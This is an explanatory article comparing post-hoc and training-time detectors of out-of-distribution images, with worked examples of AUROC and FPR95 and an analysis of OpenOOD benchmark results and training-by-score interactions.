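# Comparing post-hoc and training-time detectors of out-of-distribution inputs fairly

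## The two families of detector and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. A classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle returns one of those ten labels for every picture, even a photograph of an apple, and often with high confidence. A detector lets the system withhold the label and pass the picture to a person or a more cautious procedure. Detection is most clearly needed in areas such as medical screening and driving, where a confident wrong label can hurt someone.

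Detectors of out-of-distribution inputs fall into two families. A post-hoc detector computes a score from a trained network's outputs or internal activity without changing its weights. A training-time method changes the network before computing a score, either by fine-tuning it (training an existing network a little further) or by training a new one with an added objective. Papers on both kinds report results on the same test images, often in adjoining rows of one table. A better result is evidence of a better method only if the networks being compared had comparable training histories.

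### From image to decision

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the classes and source that the classifier trained on, while OOD inputs come from classes it never learned. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, gives apples and mountains as examples of OOD content. A blurred photograph of a dog is still ID under this definition because "dog" is one of the ten classes. The benchmark also separates near-OOD test sets, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD sets, which are clearly different. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD inputs include the everyday objects in its sister dataset, CIFAR-100, and far-OOD inputs include handwritten digits.

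A network turns an image $x$ into a label in stages. Successive layers transform the pixels until the last layer but one, the penultimate layer, produces a list of numbers $h(x)$ that summarises the image. These are the penultimate features. The final layer takes weighted sums of them, one for each of the $K$ classes:

$$f(x) = W h(x) + b$$

The $K$ results are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function then converts logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

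$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class.

A detector uses a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts the input as ID when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it otherwise (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026, *One Model, Many Behaviors*). High scores mean familiar inputs in every formula below. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequality. Because OOD inputs aren't known in advance, practitioners usually set $\lambda$ from ID data alone, so that the detector accepts a large share of ID inputs, typically 95%.

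### Measuring a score: AUROC and FPR95

Any single threshold trades missed OOD inputs against false alarms on ID ones. The most common summary avoids choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a reading that needs no curve at all, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, use it: the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. In the present notation,

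$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%.

Suppose three ID images score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images score 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. There are nine ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image. The ID image at 0.95 scores higher than all three OOD images, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 each score higher than two of them. The ID image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 77.8%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or taking logarithms would not change it. It can therefore be used to compare a detector whose scores are confined to the range from 0 to 1 with one whose scores can take any value.

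FPR95 describes a detector's performance at one strict operating point. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced the ODIN detector, defines it in the usual way, as the fraction of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when it correctly accepts 95% of ID images. With only three ID images, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.60. It then wrongly accepts the OOD image that scored 0.85, which makes the FPR95 one in three.

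Some papers swap the positive and negative classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Catching all three OOD images in the toy set requires a threshold above 0.85, which also flags the ID images at 0.80 and 0.60 and gives an FPR95 of 67%. Under the other convention, the same six scores give 33%. The AUROC is 77.8% under both, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score cancel out.

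Papers differ on whether they count ID or OOD inputs as positive when computing FPR95. For a CIFAR-10 network with a 5.16% test error and the same simple score, the outlier-exposure paper reports an FPR95 of 34.9%, while *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which counts ID inputs as positive, reports 51.0%. The two papers also tested on different OOD images, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the gap comes from the definition. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts ID inputs as positive, but the later version of the same benchmark counts OOD inputs. Below, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted, except where the text notes otherwise.

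### Scores for a frozen network

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that networks tend to give lower top probabilities to OOD inputs than to inputs they classify correctly. The probabilities are unreliable as measures of confidence, and one classifier of handwritten digits assigned 91% confidence, on average, to random noise. But a detection score only has to rank inputs, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks them well enough that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

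MSP has a blind spot that follows from its formula. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An input with logits (10, 2, 1) and an input with logits (5, −3, −4) both get an MSP of 0.9995, although the first one excites its class far more strongly. The maximum logit keeps that information:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to prefer the maximum logit to MSP. When a classifier has hundreds of classes, many of them look alike, and softmax spreads the probability among them. A familiar image can then get a low MSP just because its exact class is hard to determine. In the paper's tests, switching from MSP to maximum logit raised AUROC by 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost ten on Places365, a collection of scene photographs with 365 classes.

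The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits without normalising them:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. The negative energy is then a smoothed maximum of the logits, lying between the largest logit and $\log K$ above it. It is related to the MSP by $\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x)$. For ID inputs the largest logit tends to be high and the energy tends to be low, so the two terms partly cancel in the MSP. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, which had nearly equal MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

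The energy score has a weakness too. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither MSP nor the cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the level that the energy score measures. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless lowers the energy of ID inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class. This tendency is plausible, but its size depends on the details of training, which is one reason to expect the score to work better on some networks than on others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a different logit score, the average gap between the largest logit and all the others, based on the observation that OOD inputs tend to have flatter logits.

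Other scores ignore the logits and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and then takes the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which ID features vary widely. This simple form uses only penultimate features. The original algorithm, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), adds a small perturbation to the input, computes a distance at every layer, and combines the distances with weights from a logistic regression. Fitting that regression requires data, so a post-hoc detector can still involve some fitting of its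 own.

The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, drops the assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales each feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold without any OOD data. The method computes the $k$-th-neighbour distance for each of $n$ reference inputs, sorts the distances in ascending order, and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable false-alarm rate. With 1,000 reference inputs and $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is the 950th distance, and any new input with a larger distance counts as OOD.

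ReAct and ASH edit the activations as an input passes through the network, then compute a score, usually the energy, from the resulting logits. ReAct clips each feature at a ceiling $c$ chosen from ID data, $\tilde h_i = \min(h_i, c)$, on the reasoning that OOD inputs can drive a few features abnormally high and so inflate the logits. ASH sets the smallest activations to zero and adjusts the rest. Its scaling variant multiplies the remaining activations by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the activations before and after pruning.

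For four features with values 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 9, ReAct with a ceiling of 2 returns 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. ASH with half the features pruned has $s_1$ = 10.7 and $s_2$ = 10, which gives a factor of about 2.9, and returns 0, 0, 2.9 and 26.2. ReAct shrinks the large activation and ASH nearly triples it, but both aim to widen the gap between ID and OOD energies. Both also depend heavily on the network's activations, which training determines.

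### Methods that change the training

Outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, supplies the network with outlier data, meaning images from outside the ID classes, and penalises confident predictions on them. For an ID example $(x, y)$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda_{\text{OE}} \Big( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x') \Big)$$

The term in brackets is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight $\lambda_{\text{OE}}$ was 0.5 for image classifiers. In most of the image experiments, the team trained a network normally, fine-tuned a copy for ten epochs (passes through the ID training set), and scored the copy's outputs with MSP. The outliers for CIFAR came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large set of images scraped from the web, after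 the team removed images that also appear in CIFAR.

Hendrycks and colleagues preferred fine-tuning a trained network with the outlier exposure loss to training one from scratch because fine-tuning takes less time and sometimes less memory. On CIFAR-10, however, training from scratch with the same loss gave better results, with a classification error of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15% (with OOD as the positive class), compared with 5.27% and 9.5% for the fine-tuned network. The name "outlier exposure" therefore covers two rather different procedures, and it is not always clear from a results table which one was used.

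Energy-margin fine-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, also needs outlier data, but it acts on the energy where outlier exposure acts on the probabilities. It adds to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1, the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x')\big)^2$$

so that ID energies fall below $m_{\text{in}}$ and outlier energies rise above $m_{\text{out}}$. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were −23 and −5. An ID image with the energy of −11.19 from the earlier example would incur a penalty of 11.81² ≈ 139, and an outlier at −7.11 a penalty of 2.11² ≈ 4.5, so most of the initial pressure falls on the ID side. (These margins come from the paper's appendix. The main text lists the candidate values with the two names exchanged. Under that reading any energy between −23 and −5 would be free of penalty for both kinds of input, and the loss would open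 no gap.) The procedure starts from a trained checkpoint, that is, one saved set of weights, runs for ten epochs, and uses the energy as its score. It supplies the constraint on the level of the energy that plain cross-entropy lacks.

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no outliers. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy further just by making all its logits larger in proportion, which raises confidence without changing any prediction. LogitNorm removes this route by dividing the logits by their own length before the softmax:

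$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x) \rVert)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x) \rVert)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a small constant. Only the direction of the logit vector affects the loss. The method uses this loss instead of the ordinary one from the start of training, and its usual score is MSP, computed on the normalised logits.

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), by Du and colleagues in the same year, manufactures its outliers. During training it fits a Gaussian distribution to the penultimate features of each class and samples points $v$ from the thin outer regions of those distributions. These points are feature vectors, so the method has no need of OOD images. To the cross-entropy it adds a weighted term that teaches a small function $\varphi$ to tell the energies of real and virtual features apart:

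$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\varphi(E(v))}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{\varphi(E(x))}\big)$$

Reducing the sum makes $\varphi$ positive for virtual outliers and negative for ID inputs, and the gradient also changes the network's weights. VOS usually trains from scratch, and its score is based on the energy.

CIDER, which Ming and colleagues published in 2023, is an example of contrastive training, in which the loss pulls related examples together in feature space and pushes unrelated ones apart. It places unit-length feature vectors $z$ on a sphere and keeps a prototype $\mu_c$, also of unit length, for each class. One part of its loss draws each example towards the prototype of its own class, and the other spreads the prototypes out:

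$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot \mu_y/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z \cdot \mu_j/\tau}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \log \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\mu_i \cdot \mu_j/\tau}$$

Tight, well-separated clusters leave empty space between the classes, where OOD inputs can land far from any training example, so KNN is the natural score. CIDER needs no outlier data, and on CIFAR it trains from scratch. Zhang and colleagues note that it trains the network without the final linear classifier, so it produces no logits for computing MSP or energy unless someone trains that layer afterwards.

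The same method can also retrain a network in one part of a benchmark and fine-tune it in another. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues generally trained networks for 100 epochs. For the full ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used each training-time method's official checkpoint where one existed and otherwise fine-tuned a standard pretrained network for 30 epochs.

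### Every detector is a pair

Each of the training-time methods above also needs a score, because the loss alone doesn't flag inputs. A complete detector is therefore a pair, (training, score). A post-hoc detector is also such a pair, but its training half is easy to overlook because it is usually ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues note that post-hoc methods assume by default a classifier trained with the standard loss. In a results table, "MSP" is short for (cross-entropy, MSP), and "outlier exposure" for (outlier exposure, MSP).

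| Usual name | Training half | Usual starting point | Outlier data | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis, KNN | Cross-entropy | Finished network, no further training | None | The one in the name |
| ReAct, ASH | Cross-entropy | Finished network, no further training | None | Energy, after editing activations |
| Outlier exposure | Cross-entropy plus uniform predictions on outliers | Fine-tuning; also from scratch | Real images | MSP |
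| Energy-margin fine-tuning | Cross-entropy plus energy margins | Fine-tuning | Real images | Energy |
| LogitNorm | Cross-entropy on normalised logits | From scratch | None | MSP |
| VOS | Cross-entropy plus energy separation | From scratch | Synthetic features only | Energy |
| CIDER | Compact, well-separated clusters | From scratch | None | KNN |

The scores in the right-hand column are mostly chosen by convention. Yang and colleagues point out that post-hoc scores work with networks trained under different losses, so in principle a researcher can combine almost any row's training with another row's score. CIDER is the exception in this list because it lacks the logits that some scores need.

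The choice of score can greatly affect detection results even when the network stays the same. In an appendix to the outlier-exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues scored their fine-tuned networks with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which the outlier term of the loss minimizes, instead of MSP. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95, as that paper defines it, fell only from 9.5% to 9.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, it fell from 14.0% to 7.5%, and with random noise as the OOD input the AUROC rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The MSP results alone therefore considerably understate what the training achieved.

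The choice of training method can also depend on the score. The same paper describes its outlier loss as a design choice that depends on the detector in use, and energy-margin fine-tuning trains directly on the energy score that it later thresholds. When a table compares (outlier exposure, MSP) with (cross-entropy, energy), the two rows differ in both training and score, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to either one alone. Even "cross-entropy" describes the training only loosely, because it names the loss but leaves out the augmentation, schedule and starting weights. Two networks with that label can produce very different features and logits, even when the same score is applied to both.

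## What the largest head-to-head benchmarks found

The most extensive comparison of the two families is OpenOOD, a benchmark and public codebase for running dozens of published detectors on the same test images. Earlier papers mostly chose their own test images, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the test sets used by more than 100 recent papers. From their own results, they concluded that training-time methods do best on small datasets and post-hoc detectors on large ones. The results fit this conclusion on the smallest and largest datasets in the benchmark, but on the two in between, each family wins about half the time.

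### Two versions of OpenOOD

Yang and colleagues released the first version of OpenOOD in 2022, with 35 methods and nine benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were for OOD detection and the rest for related tasks, such as spotting defects in manufactured parts. To keep the comparison even, the team trained networks for 100 epochs with common settings and tried only five values of any setting that needed tuning. They concluded that post-hoc methods "generally outperform methods that require training", although in the paper's introduction they wrote only that these methods are "generally no worse".

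The evidence for that conclusion was limited. Yang and colleagues ran each method once, and they lacked the computing power to run any training-time method on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the training-time method LogitNorm came out ahead, with an AUROC of 92.5% on near-OOD inputs and 96.7% on far-OOD inputs, against 90.5% and 92.8% for KNN. Other training-time methods did worse and lowered the group's overall results. Outlier exposure reached only 76.4% on near-OOD inputs, well below the 86.9% of plain MSP. The team had not tuned it for its outlier data, which was the whole Tiny ImageNet training set and, as they acknowledge, not purely OOD. In the second version of the benchmark, with a more carefully chosen outlier set, outlier exposure reached 94.8%. Most of that 18-point difference probably comes from how each team set up the method.

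Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD version 1.5 in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It covers 40 methods: 20 post-hoc detectors, ten training-time methods that need no outlier data, four that do, and six kinds of data augmentation, which are reported in a separate table. The four in-distribution datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (the full 1,000-class ImageNet) and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of it. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. They did three training runs for each method, except on ImageNet-1K, where each result comes from a single network.

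For the CIFAR datasets, the team sorted OOD images into near and far by content, counting other objects as near and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far. Resemblance is harder to judge with ImageNet's 1,000 varied ID classes, so there the team sorted test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. The two hardest, SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (a hand-checked set of 5,879 images), became near-OOD. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "difficult for current detectors", which differs slightly from its meaning on CIFAR.

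### The results by dataset

Several of the best entries have not come up so far. Among the post-hoc detectors, temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before computing MSP. RMDS corrects the Mahalanobis distance using the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features mainly vary. Among the training-time methods, RotPred adds an output trained to predict how far an image has been rotated, and NPOS is a version of VOS that replaces its Gaussians with nearest-neighbour distances.

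The table below shows the highest average AUROC, in percent, that Zhang and colleagues report for each group. Outlier exposure has its own column because, in every case, it was the best of the four methods that train on outlier data.

| ID dataset and OOD group | Best post-hoc detector | Best training-time method without outlier data | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | KNN, 90.64 | RotPred, 92.68 | 94.82 |
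| CIFAR-10, far | ViM, 93.48 | LogitNorm, 96.74 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100, near | Maximum logit, 81.05 | VOS, 80.93 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-100, far | RMDS, 82.92 | RotPred, 88.40 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200, near | Temperature scaling, 83.69 | LogitNorm, 82.66 | 84.84 |
| ImageNet-200, far | ASH, 93.90 | NPOS, 94.49 | 89.02 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | ASH, 78.17 | RotPred, 76.52 | Not run |
| ImageNet-1K, far | ASH, 95.74 | CIDER, 92.18 | Not run |

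CIFAR-10 fits the summary well. LogitNorm, at 92.33 near and 96.74 far, beats every post-hoc detector in both groups, and so does RotPred. ImageNet-1K fits it too, since ASH on an ordinary network is ahead of every training-time entry in the main results. (Some combinations of data augmentation with ASH do better still.)

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 fit the rule less well. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD inputs, where training should win because the dataset is small, the maximum logit leads VOS by 0.12 points. This is effectively a tie, since the three VOS runs had a standard deviation of 0.29. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD inputs, RotPred leads the post-hoc methods by 5.5 points, the widest gap between the two families when neither uses outlier data. On ImageNet-200, post-hoc methods lead by one point on near-OOD inputs but trail NPOS by 0.6 on far-OOD inputs.

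Excluding outlier data, each family has four wins. The rule that training wins on small datasets and post-hoc detectors win on large ones correctly predicts six of the eight results. So does the rule that, regardless of dataset size, training wins on far-OOD inputs and post-hoc detectors win on near-OOD ones. There are too few datasets to determine which rule is closer to the truth.

Outlier exposure beats the best post-hoc detector on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Counting it would give training-time methods six wins of eight and leave post-hoc detectors ahead only on ImageNet-1K, where the team ran no method with outlier data. Much of outlier exposure's near-OOD advantage may come from the choice of outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the outlier set for CIFAR-100 resembles Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD inputs, which look nothing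 like the training outliers, outlier exposure does worse than the best post-hoc detector for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

Each entry in the table is also the best result in its family, selected after the results were known. ASH is the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1K, but on CIFAR-10 its near-OOD AUROC is 75.27, sixteenth out of 20 and far below MSP's. Someone who chose KNN for its CIFAR-10 results would get a near-OOD AUROC of 71.10 on ImageNet-1K, about five points below MSP's. A practitioner has to choose one detector before seeing the OOD inputs, so the best result in a family overstates the performance they can expect from that family.

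### Comparing the best of 20 with the best of ten

Judging the two groups by which one contains the top method also favours the larger group. If all 30 methods that use no outlier data were equally good and chance alone decided their order, the top method would still be post-hoc two times in three, because 20 of the 30 are post-hoc. On ImageNet-1K, where missing results leave 19 post-hoc and seven training-time methods, the probability rises to 73%.

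To see how much this matters, we can shrink the larger group. Draw seven of the 19 post-hoc entries for ImageNet-1K at random and keep the best of them. On near-OOD inputs, five of the 19 have a higher AUROC than RotPred, the best training-time method. The draw fails to include any of those five only if all seven come from the other 14, so the post-hoc side still wins with probability

$$1 - \binom{14}{7} \Big/ \binom{19}{7} \approx 0.93$$

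On far-OOD inputs, three post-hoc entries beat CIDER, and the same calculation gives 77%. For near-OOD on ImageNet-200, with nine draws from 20, it gives 86%. Group size therefore doesn't explain away these three wins, though it weakens the one on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, however, the maximum logit is the only post-hoc score above VOS, and a random ten of the 20 would include it half the time, so group size could explain that win. Training-time methods came out ahead in four cases despite being the smaller group, so equalizing the group sizes could only help them.

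These percentages are rough. MSP, temperature scaling, the maximum logit and the energy score are closely related, so the 20 post-hoc entries amount to fewer than 20 independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues also prioritized methods that were published at leading conferences and had public code, so neither family's list is a random sample of existing methods.

Comparing medians avoids the problem, since adding more methods of the same quality doesn't raise the median on average. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the median training-time method without outlier data has an AUROC of 89.6, against 83.5 for the median post-hoc detector. On ImageNet-1K, the post-hoc median is higher by about two points on near-OOD and four on far-OOD. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, the medians are nearly equal, at 80.6 and 80.5. So the results at the two ends of the size range hold for typical methods as well as for the best ones.

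### What else differs between the rows

When a typical training-time method beats a typical post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10, the gain may come from how it scores inputs rather than from its training. Most of the training-time methods have their own score, which an ordinary network often can't produce. RotPred uses its rotation output as part of the detection score. ConfBranch, an older method, trains a separate branch of the network to estimate confidence, and MOS sorts classes into a two-level hierarchy and uses a score designed for it.

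LogitNorm is a partial exception, because its usual score is MSP on normalised logits, and the benchmark also includes MSP on an ordinary network. Compared with that baseline, LogitNorm has a higher far-OOD AUROC on all four datasets, by 2.9 to 6.3 points. On near-OOD inputs, it is ahead only on CIFAR-10 and trails by 0.7 to 1.8 points on the other three. The CIFAR-10 results alone would therefore overstate LogitNorm's advantage. This pattern fits the near-and-far rule better than the small-and-large one.

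The missing results matter most on ImageNet-1K. CSI, a contrastive method, needed too much compute for the team to run on either ImageNet dataset, and VOS and NPOS needed too much on ImageNet-1K. NPOS had the highest far-OOD AUROC in the main results for ImageNet-200, so it was perhaps the training-time method most likely to do well on ImageNet-1K. The team also didn't run any method with outlier data on ImageNet-1K, because they found it hard to collect outliers that don't overlap with the test images. The finding that no training-time method beats ASH on ImageNet-1K therefore applies only to the seven they ran.

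The training setup also changes between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, along with dataset size. The ImageNet-1K experiments use a larger network and one run instead of three, and several of the training-time entries are short fine-tunes of an existing checkpoint, whereas the team trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet-200. ImageNet-200 shares its images and OOD test sets with ImageNet-1K, but it uses the same network and number of epochs as the CIFAR experiments, and post-hoc and training-time methods perform about equally on it. The clear post-hoc advantage therefore appears only where the training setup changed too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training methods may need larger models or longer training to work at scale. They may well be right, but then the ImageNet-1K results reflect the training budget as much as the methods.

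AUROC also doesn't measure a detector's effect on classification accuracy or the time it takes to process an image. Post-hoc detectors don't change accuracy. Most training-time methods lower it by less than a percentage point, but CSI lowers it from 77.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. Some detectors from both families, including ASH, KNN and RotPred, can take far longer than MSP to process an image.

### Evidence from other comparisons

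Detector rankings were already known to be unstable before OpenOOD. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and a simpler distance score of their own on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. No score beat another on all 16. The order also changed with the amount of training data. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks had the full training set, but on only three when they had a tenth of it. The team attributes this to the large amount of data needed to estimate the covariance matrix.

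They also built two small artificial datasets to show that the inconsistency doesn't come from implementation details. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about ID points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the other dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points, and MSP gets 100% while the distance gets 32.5%.

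All four scores in that study were computed from ordinary classifiers, so it does not compare post-hoc with training-time methods. But it gives a reason to doubt any general ranking drawn from a few datasets. If which score is better depends on where the OOD inputs fall, so does which post-hoc method a training-time method should be compared against. OpenOOD's eight results are also less varied than they look, because the two CIFAR benchmarks share most of their OOD images and the two ImageNet benchmarks share all of them.

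Newer results have changed one of the eight. *RankOOD* (2026) introduces a training method that teaches a network, for each class, a characteristic order of the other classes, and adds this method and a few other recent ones to the OpenOOD results. The new method's AUROC on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200 is 85.30, above both temperature scaling and outlier exposure, so post-hoc detectors no longer lead there. (The column heading reads "TinyImageNet", but the test sets and the older numbers are those of ImageNet-200.) The method doesn't beat the best post-hoc detector on near-OOD inputs for either CIFAR dataset, and it is behind ASH on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200.

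Part of RankOOD's gain may come from longer training, since it trains for 300 to 500 epochs, while Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for 100. The new table also omits RotPred, VOS and NPOS. In the far-OOD ranking, which averages over the two CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-200, the highest AUROC is 91.2 and RankOOD comes third with 89.7. RotPred would average 92.5, based on the OpenOOD results. Including RotPred and NPOS would put a different method first and move RankOOD to fifth.

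Other recent benchmarks cover only one family of detectors. Krumpl and colleagues limit theirs to post-hoc scores because, they argue, retraining takes a lot of compute at scale and these scores leave ID performance unchanged. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 post-hoc detectors on networks that predict material properties, and the best averaged an AUROC of only 53.1%. They did not test training-time methods, which might have done better.

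Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used OpenOOD's data to compare four general-purpose losses. They trained ResNet-18 five times with each loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, more repeats than in OpenOOD. The losses were cross-entropy, one that pulls examples towards a learned centre for each class, one that compares distances within triplets of images, and one that optimises the ranking of examples. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC overall on both near and far OOD data. The ordinary training behind most post-hoc detectors is therefore a strong baseline, at least against losses not designed for OOD detection.

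Even here, the score changes along with the loss. Genç and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour distance to score inputs to the triplet network, and MSP or the entropy of the predicted probabilities for the other three networks. They considered using one score for all four, but decided this would require extra modelling assumptions. They therefore describe their results as comparisons of loss-score pairings "rather than as fully factorized estimates of the training-objective effect".

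## Separating the effect of the training from the effect of the score

In several of their comparisons, Genç and colleagues changed the score along with the loss, so those results can't show how much each change contributed. Many comparisons between post-hoc detectors and training-time methods have the same problem. The standard remedy in experimental design is to apply every score to every network, then compare results that differ in only the score or only the network. How many of these combinations a study needs depends on its question.

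### Three questions and their baselines

A hospital choosing a detector wants to know which complete system to deploy, and has no reason to care whether the performance comes from the training or the score. Its baseline is the best alternative it could run, chosen without looking at the test OOD images and taking accuracy and running costs into account. That is rarely MSP on an ordinary network, because switching to a better score for the same network is usually easy.

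A researcher with a new loss wants to know whether the training change helps. The baseline is then a network with the same training recipe except for the change, and the same score has to be applied to both. (For a method that fine-tunes a checkpoint, the baseline is the same checkpoint after the same amount of extra training with the ordinary loss.)

To test whether a new score helps, a researcher can compare it with an established score on the same checkpoint. This is the easiest question to answer because it requires no training, but the result holds only for that checkpoint.

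A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a retrained network with a new score may be the best system available even if the retraining contributed nothing, in which case the hospital could have had the same result from the new score alone.

### The training-by-score grid

Put the training recipes in rows and the scores in columns, and let $A(T,S)$ be the AUROC of score $S$ on a network trained with recipe $T$. For an ordinary recipe $T_0$, a changed recipe $T_1$ and two scores $S_0$ and $S_1$, the grid has four cells. The training effect at a fixed score $S$ is the difference between the rows:

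$$A(T_1,S) - A(T_0,S)$$

The score effect at a fixed recipe $T$ is the difference between the columns:

$$A(T,S_1) - A(T,S_0)$$

The interaction is the amount by which the training effect under $S_1$ exceeds the training effect under $S_0$:

$$I = A(T_1,S_1) - A(T_1,S_0) - A(T_0,S_1) + A(T_0,S_0)$$

$I$ is also the amount by which the new training increases the score effect, because swapping the roles of training and score gives the same number. When $I$ is zero, the effect of changing both is the sum of the two separate effects.

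OpenOOD includes a grid of this kind for data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to add variety. Zhang and colleagues applied several scores to networks trained with six augmentation methods. One of them, AugMix, blends several randomly distorted copies of each training image. These are its near-OOD results on ImageNet-1K, in percent:

| Training recipe | MSP | ASH | Score effect |
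|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ordinary augmentation | 76.02 | 78.17 | 2.15 |
| Cross-entropy with AugMix | 77.49 | 82.16 | 4.67 |
| Training effect | 1.47 | 3.99 | Interaction: 2.52 |

AugMix improves results by 1.47 points with MSP and 3.99 with ASH, so the size of its benefit depends on the score. A study that used only MSP would have understated the improvement with ASH by well over half.

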